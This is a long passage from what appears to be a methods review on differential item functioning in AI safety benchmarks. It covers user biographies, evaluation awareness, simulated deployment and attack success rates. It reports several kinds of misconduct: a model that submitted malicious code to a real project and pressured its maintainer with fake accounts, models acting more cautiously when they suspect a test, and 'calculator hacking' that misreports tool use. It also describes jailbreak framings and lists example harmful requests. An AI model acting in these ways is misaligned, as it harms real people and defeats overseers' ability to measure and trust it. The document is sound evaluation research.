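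### Why a gap between users is not yet DIF

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have applied a differential item functioning (DIF) test to user conditions. The nearest work compares languages. Dhar and colleagues found that the flagged items in their translated benchmarks shifted by about 38 percentage points on average, but that figure can't be applied to user biographies.

The studies of users mostly report averages, which can't distinguish a change in the model's general tendency from a change on particular items. In the study by Fang and colleagues, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 11 points lower with an advantaged profile, equivalent to between three and four of the 33 questions. It may have got the same few questions wrong with nearly every such profile, or become slightly less accurate on all 33.

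*Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) shows that counting the prompts that switch doesn't solve the problem either. The study asked two open models for one-sentence responses to unfinished Wikipedia sentences, such as "Social anarchism has also advocated the conversion". The user either stated an identity or wrote the instruction in a dialect. Qwen 3 never refused. Gemma 3 12B gave these results on 2,201 prompts.

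| User | Refusals | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| States that he is Black | 637 | 28.9% |
| States that he is White | 455 | 20.7% |
| States that he is Singaporean | 414 | 18.8% |
| Writes in African American English | 119 | 5.4% |
| Writes in standard English, no biography | 100 | 4.5% |
| Writes in Singlish (Singaporean English) | 18 | 0.8% |

In Haq and Saldías's results, only Singlish produced fewer refusals than standard English with no biography. African American English produced slightly more, although they describe dialect as a "jailbreak" that bypasses safety filters. Whether an identity was stated made more difference than which one it was. Each of the three biographies raised the refusal rate by at least 14 points, while the highest and lowest biographies differed by 10.

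Very few of these were safety refusals. In 98% of cases, Gemma asked for clarification or the rest of the sentence, and only 38 responses declined outright. Haq and Saldías count both because the user goes without an answer either way. That is reasonable for a study of service quality, but a tester who used the same count to study whether a model refuses harmful requests would be measuring the wrong trait.

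Gemma refused 706 prompts under some identities and answered the same prompts under others, but this can happen without DIF. It refused 637 prompts for the Black profile and only 18 for Singlish, so at least 619 prompts had to have mixed results, whatever the cause. Suppose a biography increases Gemma's inclination to ask for clarification by the same number of logits on every prompt. Prompts that were already close to even odds would switch and most others would not, producing several hundred mixed prompts with no DIF.

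The same reasoning applies to Claude's refusals about weapons and nuclear power in the biography study, because a generally more cautious model would start refusing on those subjects first.

The statistical model used by Haq and Saldías gives better evidence, because it allowed the effect of identity to vary between prompts about gender, race, religion and politics. The gap between the Black and White profiles did not differ significantly between these topics. This is consistent with a general shift, but the estimates were imprecise. The ratio of the effect on political prompts to the effect on gender prompts could have been anywhere from 0.43 to 2.09. Shifts on individual prompts could also cancel out within a topic. And because only one AI model refused anything, we can't tell from this study whether the pattern holds for others.

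### A reanalysis for user contexts

Fang and colleagues' data have the right form for a first attempt, with 15 models, 33 questions and 60 profile versions. But the models come from eight developers, so the test that reverses the signs of all of a developer's changes together can't give a p-value below 2/256, or about 0.8%. At least six of the 33 questions would have to reach that minimum before the Benjamini-Hochberg method could flag any of them.

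A new study of refusals could be more sensitive. Suppose the tester wants to compare photographers with accountants.

1. **Collect the responses.** Choose 20 models from ten developers and 50 requests. Write ten biographies that state each occupation and ten conversations that imply it, with matched wording. Add ten neutral texts of the same length. If each model answers each request once with each text, the study has 50,000 answers.
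2. **Label the requests.** Before seeing any answers, decide for which requests the right answer should depend on the user, and give those separate scoring rules. Name the requests whose meaning might change.
3. **Calculate a matching score.** For each request, use the model's answers to the other requests under the same kind of user. In this crossed design, that means subtracting the average change on the other requests from the change on the one under test.
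4. **Test each request for an item-by-user effect.** Check whether its relative change differs from zero across developers. Then repeat the analysis leaving out one biography at a time.
5. **Read the answers to every flagged request**, from both kinds of user.

The respondents have to be different models rather than one model prompted to play many people. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* (2026) tried both ways of estimating how well reading questions distinguish strong students from weak ones. Estimates from four prompt conditions of a single model had almost no correlation with values from real students (−0.006 on average), while estimates from several models, each under one prompt condition, had a correlation of 0.21.

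Comparing the two occupations directly is better than comparing each with no biography, because adding any biography can have a large effect, as it did in Gemma. The neutral texts show how large that effect is.

With ten developers, the smallest possible p-value is 2/1,024, just under 0.2%. After a Bonferroni correction, the tester can test at most 25 requests for one pair of users, because the cutoff for 26 would be lower than that. The other 25 requests can be used only for matching. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that a fixed set of 25 well-chosen items was enough to estimate each of their three traits, so 25 is a workable number. But those sets come from answers to ordinary benchmark prompts, and the tester would still have to check that the items work the same way when a biography is present.

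Here is an invented result for six requests, averaged over the models. Negative numbers mean fewer refusals for photographers than for accountants.

| Request | Change in log odds of refusal | Relative to the other five | After removing the last request from the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break into a neighbor's house | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Forge a prescription | −0.2 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| Write a threatening letter | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 |
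| Buy a stolen passport | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Track an ex-partner's phone | −0.3 | +0.4 | 0 |
| Shoot a couple at night without being noticed | −2.3 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

If the models refused every request 90% of the time for accountants, their average for photographers would be about 80%. The last request would account for seven of those ten points. It also distorts the matching score, so photographers seem to get more refusals on the other five requests until the tester removes it from the score. After that, the tester finds that refusals fell by about 0.3 logits on all six requests and by a further 2 logits on the last.

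### Reading the flagged requests

The models' answers probably explain the result for the last request. From a photographer, "shoot a couple" is a question about candid pictures, and the models recommend lenses. In that context, the request no longer measures willingness to help with violence, so the tester should reword it or drop it from this comparison.

| Pattern in the test | What the answers contain | Interpretation | What to do |
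|---|---|---|---|
| All requests shift by a similar amount | The same kinds of answer, with more or fewer refusals | A general change in caution | Report a separate trait level for each kind of user |
| One or a few requests shift | Answers to a different question | The items changed meaning | Reword or drop them |
| Related requests shift together | Help that suits the user's role and needs | Justified adaptation | Split each into two items with their own scoring rules |
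| Related requests shift together | Help that the user's role doesn't justify | A safety failure limited to those requests | Keep the items and report them separately |

The last two rows look identical in the statistics, so two reviewers should independently classify the answers using the rules written before the study. For example, models might give a nurse more information about dangerous doses. Most reviewers will accept answers that explain maximum doses and signs of poisoning, but if the answers explain how to hide an overdose from a coroner, the biography has worked as a pretext.

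A shift common to all the requests could also mean that every item became easier, but comparing harmful tasks with harmless versions of them helps to interpret it. If the log-odds of refusal rise by a similar amount on both, the biography has probably made the model more reluctant in general rather than better at recognizing harm. Yildirim found that refusals rose on both kinds of task, which fits this pattern.

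These patterns can also occur together or differ between models. Photographers might get less caution from one developer's models and more from another's, while all the models misread the same request. The tester should look at each developer's results before averaging them. It also helps to analyze outright refusals separately from how much help the model gave, since one can change without the other, as happened for the recognized AI figures.

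A user's biography can also affect answers by suggesting to the model that it is being tested. When Zhong and colleagues described invented users as people who test Claude for misaligned behavior, Claude's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in up to 48% of responses, compared with 1.5% in their main experiment. If answers to an item change for such a user, the model may be responding to the apparent test instead of the person.

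## Testing whether items change between test and deployment

A model can sometimes recognize a safety benchmark as a test even when nothing in the prompt says so. The requests are often tidier and more extreme than the ones users write, and the files and tools available to an agent may be suspiciously convenient. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell, or its stated belief, that someone is testing it. If a model is more careful when it suspects a test, obvious test items measure its caution under observation rather than the caution it shows on ordinary-looking items. A total score then mixes the two, and an item may work differently when a real user sends it.

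Test and deployment are like any other contexts, except that a tester can create only the test. Anything a tester sends is part of a test, so most experiments instead vary the signs that the model is being tested.

### Requests described as real or graded

In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) studied 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, including base models without instruction training. In one experiment, 35 of the models responded to harmful HarmBench requests in five versions. One version kept the original wording, one presented the situation as real, and one included a notice that a grader would assess the response. Nayan and colleagues call the other two "academic standard" and "structured deception". GPT-5.4 nano, a small OpenAI model, judged 19,775 responses, 113 for each model in each version.

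They measure the effect of a framing with the Safety Validity Gap:

SVG = |S₁ − S₂|

S₁ and S₂ are the values of a safety measure, such as the compliance rate, in two contexts that differ only in how much they resemble a test. The table shows average compliance under two scoring methods.

| Version | Model judge | Keyword scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| "Real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
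| Answer will be graded | 13.2% | 17.4% |
| Academic standard | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

Telling models about the grader and telling them the situation was real each reduced compliance by roughly 30% from the original level. Compliance was one percentage point lower when the prompt called the situation real, whereas it should be lowest when models know about the grader if they behave best under observation. Most of the effect may therefore come from reminding the model that its answer has consequences. Some models may also have taken the insistence that a situation was real as a hint that it wasn't.

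In these averages, models were safer when the prompt called the situation real. That doesn't support Nayan and colleagues' description of benchmark results as an optimistic upper bound on how safely models behave in deployment. Neither does their experiment on one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they altered its internal activity. Pushing that activity toward the pattern associated with tests raised the success rate of harmful requests by 7.5 percentage points, and pushing it toward the deployment pattern lowered the rate by about as much.

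The gap measure also loses information. Taking the absolute value discards the direction of the change, so Nayan and colleagues recommend reporting signed differences as well. Averaging across models can also cancel out opposite changes. Calling a request hypothetical raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points, yet neither of the last two versions in the table moved the average of all 35 models by more than 0.1. And because the gap compares totals, it can't separate a general change in caution from DIF.

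The scoring method mattered more than the framing. Across 140 comparisons with the original wording (four changed versions for each of 35 models), the model judge found 21 significant effects and keyword scoring found one. The two methods agreed almost exactly on the original requests but differed by five points on the "real" version. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the keyword search missed a drop in compliance, perhaps because models declined in words it didn't recognize. That is plausible, but a judge that read the framing could also have scored answers by a different standard. Human labels for some answers from each version would show which explanation is right.

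As a control, the study sent 120 harmless requests in the same form, and compliance never changed by more than 0.83 percentage points, or one request. This suggests the software worked properly, but compliance with harmless requests rarely varies, so the control doesn't show how much chance affects borderline ones. It also doesn't show what effect an unrelated sentence of similar length would have.

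In a separate experiment on one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, whether items seemed to change depended on what counted as a pass. The experiment used 2,587 pairs of prompts that presented the same task as real or as hypothetical. Outright refusals fell from 16.5% when the task was real to 10.7% when it was hypothetical, but compliance stayed at about 11% because most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. The hypothetical items therefore appear 0.5 logits harder if only refusals count as passes, but almost unchanged if ambiguous answers count too.

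### An agent told that its target was real

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a similar manipulation on a much stronger model after an incident in July 2026. During a cybersecurity exercise with internet access, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. Its reasoning described the maintainer as a simulated persona. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unsanctioned actions affecting real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs.

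In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the exercise in a simulation. They stopped the transcript just before Mythos 5 submitted the code. They then edited the summary Mythos 5 uses to remember its earlier work, suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise and that Mythos 5 was on the real internet. Mythos 5 then continued for up to 50 turns while another model invented the outside world's responses.

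Mythos 5 attacked in every run, even with 16 edits. Adding a section that told it not to attack reduced this to three of 25 runs (12%, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 30%), so the model was evidently able to use the summary.

An item on which the model always attacks is poorly suited to detecting moderate shifts. If the true attack rate were 99.9%, a fall of 2 logits would lower it only to 99.3%. The replay therefore rules out a large effect of these statements in this scenario, but they might matter more in a scenario where the model attacks about half the time. The replay was also a simulation, so a model that disbelieved the edits would have been right.

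When asked directly, with about four edits in place, Mythos 5 usually said that attacking would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the exercise, but it attacked anyway. Six of the seven models in this comparison frequently attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. Questions about whether an action is harmful therefore cannot replace items that give the model a chance to act.

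The seventh model, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues think this may be partly because it more often suspected that its alignment was being tested. They left GPT-6 Astra out of the comparison because it recognized the simulation too often. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models behave better because of training or because of test awareness. The attack rate alone doesn't show which explanation is right, because better values and better recognition of tests would both lower it.

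Bad behavior is easier to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat it as important evidence even when the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. In the original incident, Mythos 5 called the situation a simulation when the people involved were real.

### What makes an item look like a test

Models could be responding to a test's purpose or only to its layout. Nayan and colleagues asked their 37 models to classify 500 chat transcripts as test or deployment, and 24 did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had a 71% chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random deployment transcript, compared with 82% for people. But test questions usually look different from deployment prompts, with labeled options or exam-style wording. The study used 5,733 prompts in a two-by-two design to separate the effects of format and context.

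| | From an evaluation | From deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark format | A test question laid out as usual | An ordinary request laid out like a test question |
| Casual format | A test question in the style of a chat | An ordinary chat request |

Most of the apparent awareness disappeared. The best of 32 models scored 62%. Gemma 2 9B fell from 68% on the transcripts to 51%, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 64% to 49%. Those two models had learned to recognize the benchmark format, so they were right about more than 90% of the evaluation prompts in that format but almost none of the deployment prompts in it.

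Different measures of awareness also showed little correlation with one another. Nayan and colleagues computed 15 correlations among six measures, including the transcript task, the two-by-two task and how easily a classifier could identify the context from a model's internal activity. Only one correlation was significant. With about 35 models, the study could have missed moderate correlations. For example, an observed value of −0.18 is compatible with a true value from about −0.5 to 0.2. Still, a tester can't assume that a single awareness score represents all six measures.

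The significant correlation (−0.79) was counterintuitive. Models that were better at recognizing test transcripts were less affected by the framing of harmful requests, even after controlling for model size. A model's ability to recognize tests is therefore a poor guide to how much a test changes its behavior.

Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, distinguish two other sources of recognition. The task may be suspicious, for example when it gives an agent an easy chance to sabotage safety research, or the environment may be unconvincing, with odd tools or implausible replies. They took records of AISI staff using the coding agent Claude Code, summarized the tasks, and had a simulator recreate them. Because the tasks stayed the same, any remaining difference came from the environment.

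When shown one real and one simulated transcript, most models picked out the simulation less often than chance, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. But all the models could tell the sabotage scenarios from real use. This may be unavoidable, because a test of sabotage has to include an opportunity for sabotage. Souly and colleagues point out that recognition does no harm if the same task would make the model equally suspicious in deployment.

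They also found that, with reasoning switched on, the Opus preview brought up testing without being asked in 17.1% of cases and Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. But the Opus preview was slightly better at recognizing the sabotage tests when asked directly, so counting spontaneous remarks would have ranked the two models in the wrong order.

Making a test more realistic can change the item as well as its context. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had the tested model criticize each step of a simulated audit and suggest how to make it look more like real use. They measured realism by how often the model judged an audit more realistic than a real conversation. If the two were equally convincing, the audit would win 50% of the time. The revisions raised the win rate from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, from 14% to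 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash, and only from 1% to 6% for GPT-5.5.

A judge's ratings of worrying behavior rose for three of the four models and fell for GPT-5.5, partly because the revised audits contained different requests. In the original audits, GPT-5.5 sometimes took drastic steps, such as e-mailing a regulator, when it was bluntly ordered to ignore wrongdoing and had nobody else to turn to. The revised audits didn't combine those conditions. Sonnet 4.6 had refused when the harm was stated openly, but went along with it when it was part of routine work. These findings are useful, but the scenarios were rewritten, as in a loose translation, so a different answer isn't evidence that the original item has differential item functioning (DIF).

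Ahlqvist and colleagues also recreated 50 real coding tasks, starting each audit with the user's actual first message. They tried the revisions and, separately, ran the model inside the agent software that customers use. With either method, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 each preferred the audit in fewer than 20% of pairs. Souly and colleagues had come much closer to parity with earlier models, so newer models may be better at noticing small flaws, although the two studies built and compared their transcripts differently.

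### Regenerating answers to real conversations

Another approach is to test a new model on conversations from deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took ChatGPT conversations from users who allowed such use and removed identifying details. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had a new OpenAI model write the next reply. They used about 1.3 million conversations from four deployments and tracked 20 kinds of misbehavior.

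The simulated conversations were much harder to recognize as tests than traditional evaluations. A detector built on GPT-5.2 labeled 98.9% to 100% of runs from each type of traditional evaluation as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations. On this and two other measures of awareness, the simulations were within a factor of 2.6 of real conversations. The traditional evaluations covered scheming, cheating on tasks, coding and mathematics, but not single harmful requests, which may be less consistently recognizable as tests.

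Among misbehaviors whose real rate changed by at least half, simulation correctly predicted a rise or fall 84% of the time. In the categories of forbidden content that OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts also covers, simulation was right 92% of the time and the difficult prompts were right 54% of the time. For GPT-5.4, the only release with forecasts fixed before anyone saw the outcomes, simulation did not beat the guess that every rate would stay the same. Simulation was closer than that guess in 11 of the 20 categories, and among the 11 categories whose rates changed substantially, it was closer in eight.

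Williams and colleagues also, in effect, tested invariance between simulation and deployment. They had GPT-5.4 regenerate replies in its own past conversations and compared them with what it had done in deployment. The model and the conversations were the same, so the differences came mainly from the simulation software. These differences accounted for most of the largest forecast errors. The worst error involved "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

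When a behavior is rare, the logarithm of the ratio between two rates is nearly the shift in logits, so the 21-fold error for calculator hacking is about 3 logits. With a perfect simulation, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, or 0.9 logits. The shift varied so much across categories that no single correction to the overall rate could have fixed it. This is DIF at the level of whole categories, and it arose even though the models rarely recognized the conversations as tests.

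### Asking whether recognizability predicts DIF

None of these studies tested whether the items that look most like tests are the ones that change between test and deployment. Testing this requires a score for how recognizable each item is as a test, a set of cues, and several models from each of many developers.

A yes-or-no detector is too blunt for the scores if it calls nearly every item a test. Pairwise comparisons give a finer scale. The tester shows a rating model two items, asks which is more likely to come from a test, and estimates the scores from

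log odds that item i looks more like a test than item j = rᵢ − rⱼ

Mixing in requests from real chats makes one end of the scale represent ordinary use. The raters should be models outside the study, and the tester should swap the order of the items in half the comparisons.

Each tested model then answers every item with several cues in the system prompt, such as a notice that a grader will assess the response, a statement that the user is a customer, or an irrelevant sentence of the same length. The tester should vary the format separately from these cues. For each item, the tester computes the change in the log odds of refusal between two cues, subtracts the average change over all items, and fits

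relative changeᵢ = βrᵢ + eᵢ

with the scores centered so that they average zero. The slope β shows how strongly recognizability predicts an item's shift, and eᵢ is whatever else makes it shift.

The expected sign of β depends on the cue. Adding a grading notice should have the largest effect on requests that otherwise look ordinary, because the others already look like tests to the model. β should therefore be negative if models refuse more when a request looks like a test. Removing signs of testing should have the largest effect on requests that are recognizable as tests. The table gives invented results for adding a grading notice.

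| Request | Recognizability | Change if suspicion matters | Change if every item moves equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an ex-partner's e-mail | −1.5 | +0.9 | +0.5 |
| Fake a landlord's reference | −1.0 | +0.8 | +0.5 |
| Buy pills without a prescription | −0.5 | +0.6 | +0.5 |
| Write a program that steals passwords | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 |
| Make a nerve agent | +1.0 | +0.2 | +0.5 |
| Build a bomb, step by step | +1.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

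The average change is 0.5 logits in both columns. In the first, the change falls by about 0.26 logits for each unit of recognizability. In the second, the slope is zero.

Testing the slope has practical advantages over testing items one at a time. Adding the same number to every item's change doesn't affect the slope, so the tester doesn't need anchor items. It is also a single test, so it needs no correction for testing hundreds of items. With 50 requests, scores with a standard deviation of 1, and other variation of 0.7 logits between items, the standard error of the slope β is about 0.1. That is small enough to detect a slope of 0.26, though a shift of that size in a single item would usually go unnoticed. The result should also hold across developers, but the 35 models in the framing experiment come from only four companies, so a test that reverses each company's results together can't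 give a p-value below 2/16, or 12.5%.

The main problem is that requests recognizable as tests also tend to be blatantly harmful. If a model refuses the bomb request ten times out of ten both with and without the notice, its measured change is zero regardless of the true shift, and β comes out negative for the wrong reason. One remedy is to write each request twice, once as a benchmark might ("Provide step-by-step instructions for breaking into a locked car") and once as a user might ("how do i get into a locked car thats not mine"). People can check that the two are equally harmful. The tester then compares shifts within each pair, excluding pairs where models refuse either version almost every time.

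### When signs of testing move every item

In the last column of the table, every item shifts by the same amount, so none is flagged for DIF. But if the signs of testing in an ordinary benchmark raise refusal on every item by 0.5 logits, a model that refuses 80% of harmful requests in the benchmark would refuse 71% in deployment, or 60% if the shift is 1 logit.

A flat slope could also mean that the models recognized every item as a test from the start. A grading notice would then add no information, so finding no effect of the notice would not show that the models behave the same way in deployment. The slope also would not reveal a model that underperforms only on a few chosen items. Person-fit statistics are better suited to that problem.

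Adding signs of testing to a real conversation is easier than removing them from a benchmark. A developer could take borderline requests from its own traffic, add a grading notice to half, and regenerate the replies. Suspicion of testing would start low, so the average change would estimate the notice's effect on refusals in ordinary use. Outside researchers could do the same with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In the forecasting study, estimates based on WildChat were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The notice is only one sign of testing, however, so the full difference between a benchmark and deployment may be larger.

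To measure the full difference, the tester needs data from deployment itself. One option is to find real requests that match benchmark items, have the same judge score both sets of answers without knowing their source, and compare the refusal rates. If models refuse 80% of the benchmark items and 60% of the matching real requests, the gap is about 1 logit. The real requests serve as an outside anchor, but they may also come with more context or a better reason for asking. Measuring rare behavior takes a lot of traffic. If a behavior occurs ten times per 100,000 replies, estimating its rate with a standard error of 20% of that rate requires about 25 cases, or 250,000 replies.

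Some items have no counterpart in deployment. For example, few users give a model a chance to sabotage safety research, and a developer would not wait for enough real cases before deciding whether to release the model. For these items, a tester can make the environment more convincing and check whether the results change, but cannot compare the results with a production rate.

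## Comparing models when some items are not invariant

A tester can't tell from DIF alone whether a comparison between models is wrong, because a few shifted items can reverse a ranking and dozens can leave it unchanged.

### A reversed ranking

Suppose a benchmark has 100 harmful requests, all with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1. Model A has a trait level of 1.0 and Model B has 0.8, so A should refuse 73% of the requests and B 69%. The tester then adds a biography describing the user as a pest controller. Twenty of the requests are about poisons, and the biography makes those 1.5 logits harder for A to refuse but has no effect on B.

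| | 80 other requests | 20 poison requests | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, no biography | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Model A, biography | 73% | 38% | 66% |
| Model B, with or without | 69% | 69% | 69% |

With the biography, B has the higher score, although A is more cautious on 80 of the 100 requests. Twelve affected requests would have been enough to put B ahead. Collecting more answers doesn't correct the order. With 50 independent answers per request, the standard error of the three-point difference is about 0.9 points, so the reversed order would look well established.

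The ranking changes because the biography affects the two models differently. If it had made the poison requests 1.5 logits harder for B as well, B's score would have fallen to 62% and A would still lead. When all items have the same discrimination, a shift shared by every model can't change their order within a context, because the model with the higher trait level is still more likely to pass each item. A shared shift can still change their order if the tester compares models across contexts. If the biography affected both models equally but only A received it, A would again score 66% and B 69%.

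A DIF test that averages over models can miss the shifts that most affect a ranking, so the tester also needs to estimate how much each item's shift varies between models.

### Shifts that cancel

Now suppose the biography makes 20 requests 0.5 logits harder and another 20 requests 0.66 logits easier, for both models. Forty of the 100 items have DIF, but A still scores 73% and B 69%. The second shift is larger because the two must cancel in percentage points, not logits. Equal and opposite shifts of 1.5 logits on the same 40 requests would not change the score of a model at 50%, but they would lower A's score from 73% to 70%.

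The same holds for graded scores. Sočan (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Invariance*, points out that comparing total scores requires only that the sums of the items' loadings and intercepts match between groups, so single items can differ. But the differences cancel only across the full set of items. A 40-item version of the benchmark that kept the 20 harder requests and replaced the 20 easier ones with unaffected ones would lower A's score by about five points.

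Sočan's main result is that even full scalar invariance doesn't guarantee that two respondents with the same total have the same expected trait level. A total is partly noise, so the best estimate of each respondent's trait lies somewhat closer to the average of its own group. If the totals are equally reliable in both groups, the expected traits differ by

κ(1 − ω)

where κ is the difference between the group averages and ω is the share of the variation in total scores that the trait explains. With κ = 0.5 standard deviations and ω = 0.8, the gap is 0.1, and Sočan treats anything below 0.2 as negligible. A benchmark with hundreds of items and repeated answers should have an ω close to 1, so the problem mainly concerns short tests.

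Tse, Lai and Zhang (2023), in *Does strict invariance matter?*, found that equal loadings and thresholds are not enough to compare average trait levels when items are pass-or-fail, because noise also affects the pass rate. Suppose a model's average tendency to refuse is one standard deviation of noise above an item's threshold. The model then passes 84% of the time. If a new context doubles that standard deviation but leaves the average tendency and the threshold unchanged, the pass rate falls to 69%.

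### Comparing attack success rates

Red teams, which attack AI systems to find their weaknesses, often report an *attack success rate*, the share of harmful goals that an attack achieved. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions that together are sufficient for comparing two such rates. *Conceptual coherence* means that the rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and *measurement validity* means that they estimate those quantities accurately.

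Chouldechova and colleagues define the quantity by specifying what counts as success, the distribution of harmful goals, and the attacker's resources and constraints. The tester must also specify how to combine several attempts at one goal into a single result.

That last choice undermined a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B Chat, which reported success rates of 89% and 31%. For the attack with the higher rate, the researchers collected 392 responses to each request and scored the most promising one. For the other, they scored a single response. If a request succeeds 1% of the time, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success, so the gap is weak evidence of which attack is better. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent plain harmful requests to Llama 2 7B Chat, without any attack, 50 times each at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for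 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attacks in an earlier study had reached 88%, though with a different judge.

The number of attempts can also change how two models compare. Suppose one model has a 20% chance of complying with any request on each attempt, and another always complies with a fifth of the requests and never with the rest. With one attempt per request, both have a success rate of 20%. With ten attempts, the share of requests they comply with at least once is about 89% for the first model and 20% for the second.

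To show how measurement validity can fail, Chouldechova and colleagues consider two systems that attackers defeat half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on both. On one system, the judge correctly labels 76% of successful attacks and mislabels 16% of failed ones as successful. On the other, it correctly labels 90% and mislabels 30%. The reported success rates are 46% and 60%, so the systems appear to differ by 14 points. Checking the judge's overall accuracy on each system would not reveal the problem.

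Changing the judge can reverse a ranking in practice too. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which a rule-based judge gave an attack a success rate of 24% against Claude Haiku and 40% against Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave it 64% against Haiku and 36% against Sonnet.

### What to do with the shifted items

The right remedy depends on why an item changed. The preprint *Don't let MI be misunderstood* similarly treats invariance in psychological tests as a question about causes rather than a statistical formality. The table applies six remedies to the pest controller example.

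| Remedy | What it assumes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Repair the items | A new wording or scoring rule removes the cause | Unknown until the tester runs them again |
| Drop the items | The remaining items cover the behavior of interest | A 73%, B 69% |
| Free their parameters | The other items are invariant | A leads by 0.2 logits |
| Report each context separately | Readers know which context applies to them | A leads without the biography, B leads with it |
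| Weight contexts by expected use | The tester knows how common each context is | A leads if under 58% of users have such a biography |
| Report the range over several anchor sets | Each anchor set is plausible | A leads by 0.2 logits or B by 0.1 |

If an item has a mistranslation or an ambiguous phrase, the natural choice is to repair it. The repaired prompt is a new item, so the tester has to run it in every context and can't combine the new results with the old ones.

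Dropping items is reasonable if they no longer measure the behavior, as when a photographer asks how to "shoot a couple". It is a mistake in the pest controller example if A's answers explain how to poison a person. A's refusal rate on those requests fell from 73% to 38%, and dropping them would put A back in the lead by deleting its failures. Automatically removing every flagged item is especially risky because it removes the requests on which the context matters most, and those may be why the tester added the context. People should read the answers before dropping any items, and the tester should publish the results for those dropped.

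Freeing the items' parameters, as in partial invariance, has much the same drawback. The items stay in the data, but they no longer affect the estimated difference. Because the shift here is specific to A, the analyst would have to free the poison items for A alone, and A's answers to them would then not affect its estimated trait. With three or more contexts, each pair may also be compared on different items. English and Thai might share one set of invariant items and English and Swahili another, so the estimated differences may not be consistent with each other.

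Reporting results separately for each context avoids assuming that items work the same way in all of them. A tester can also report results separately for each kind of item, as Stewart and colleagues did when they compared OpenAI and Anthropic models. The disadvantage is that there may no longer be a single winner.

Weighting the results by how often each context occurs gives each model a single refusal rate. If a share w of conversations includes the biography, A's overall rate is 73.1 − 7.1w and B's is 69.0, so the two are equal at w = 0.58. This calculation treats every failure as equally serious. A tester who considers help with poisons worse than the other failures could weight those requests more heavily, which would favor B.

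The anchor ranges come from estimating both models' traits with the biography present. If the 80 other requests are the anchors, A's trait is 1.0 and A leads B by 0.2. If the tester instead assumes that the shifts average zero over all 100 requests, A's trait is about 0.7 and B leads by 0.1. Using only the poison requests as anchors would give B a lead of 1.3 logits, but it is implausible that a pest controller's biography leaves those requests unchanged. The range is useful only if the tester excludes such anchor sets in advance. If the remaining sets put different models ahead, the tester should report that the trait estimates don't determine which model ranks higher.

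### Is invariance necessary for comparing averages?

Researchers who compare countries have argued about this for several years. In *Non-invariance?*, Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023) call non-invariance an overstated problem. They argue that it often comes from arithmetic and does not show that people in different cultures understand the questions differently. When a country's average is close to an endpoint of the survey scale, its answers have less room to vary, which changes the correlations between items. They also found that non-invariance did not affect how well an index of "emancipative values" related to other variables.

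Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023), in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that factor models for ordered categories already handle the endpoint problem. Suppose two pass-or-fail items both have a discrimination of 1, and have difficulties of 0 and −2, in two groups of AI models. In the group with traits around 0, a small rise in the trait increases the pass rates by about 25 and 10 percentage points per logit. In the group with traits around 2, the figures are about 10 and 2. In a linear factor model, the loadings would appear to have changed by different proportions, even though neither item changed. A logistic model would recover the same discrimination and difficulties in both groups. The problem matters for safety benchmarks, where many items have pass rates close to 100%, but it is a reason to use item response theory rather than to abandon invariance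 tests.

Meuleman and colleagues also object to using scores' relationships with other variables as a substitute for invariance, because comparing those relationships assumes that the scores are comparable. Suppose refusal scores in Swahili predict which models cause the most harm in real conversations. If a lenient judge adds ten points to every model's Swahili score, the correlation stays the same, but the comparison with English is wrong by ten points.

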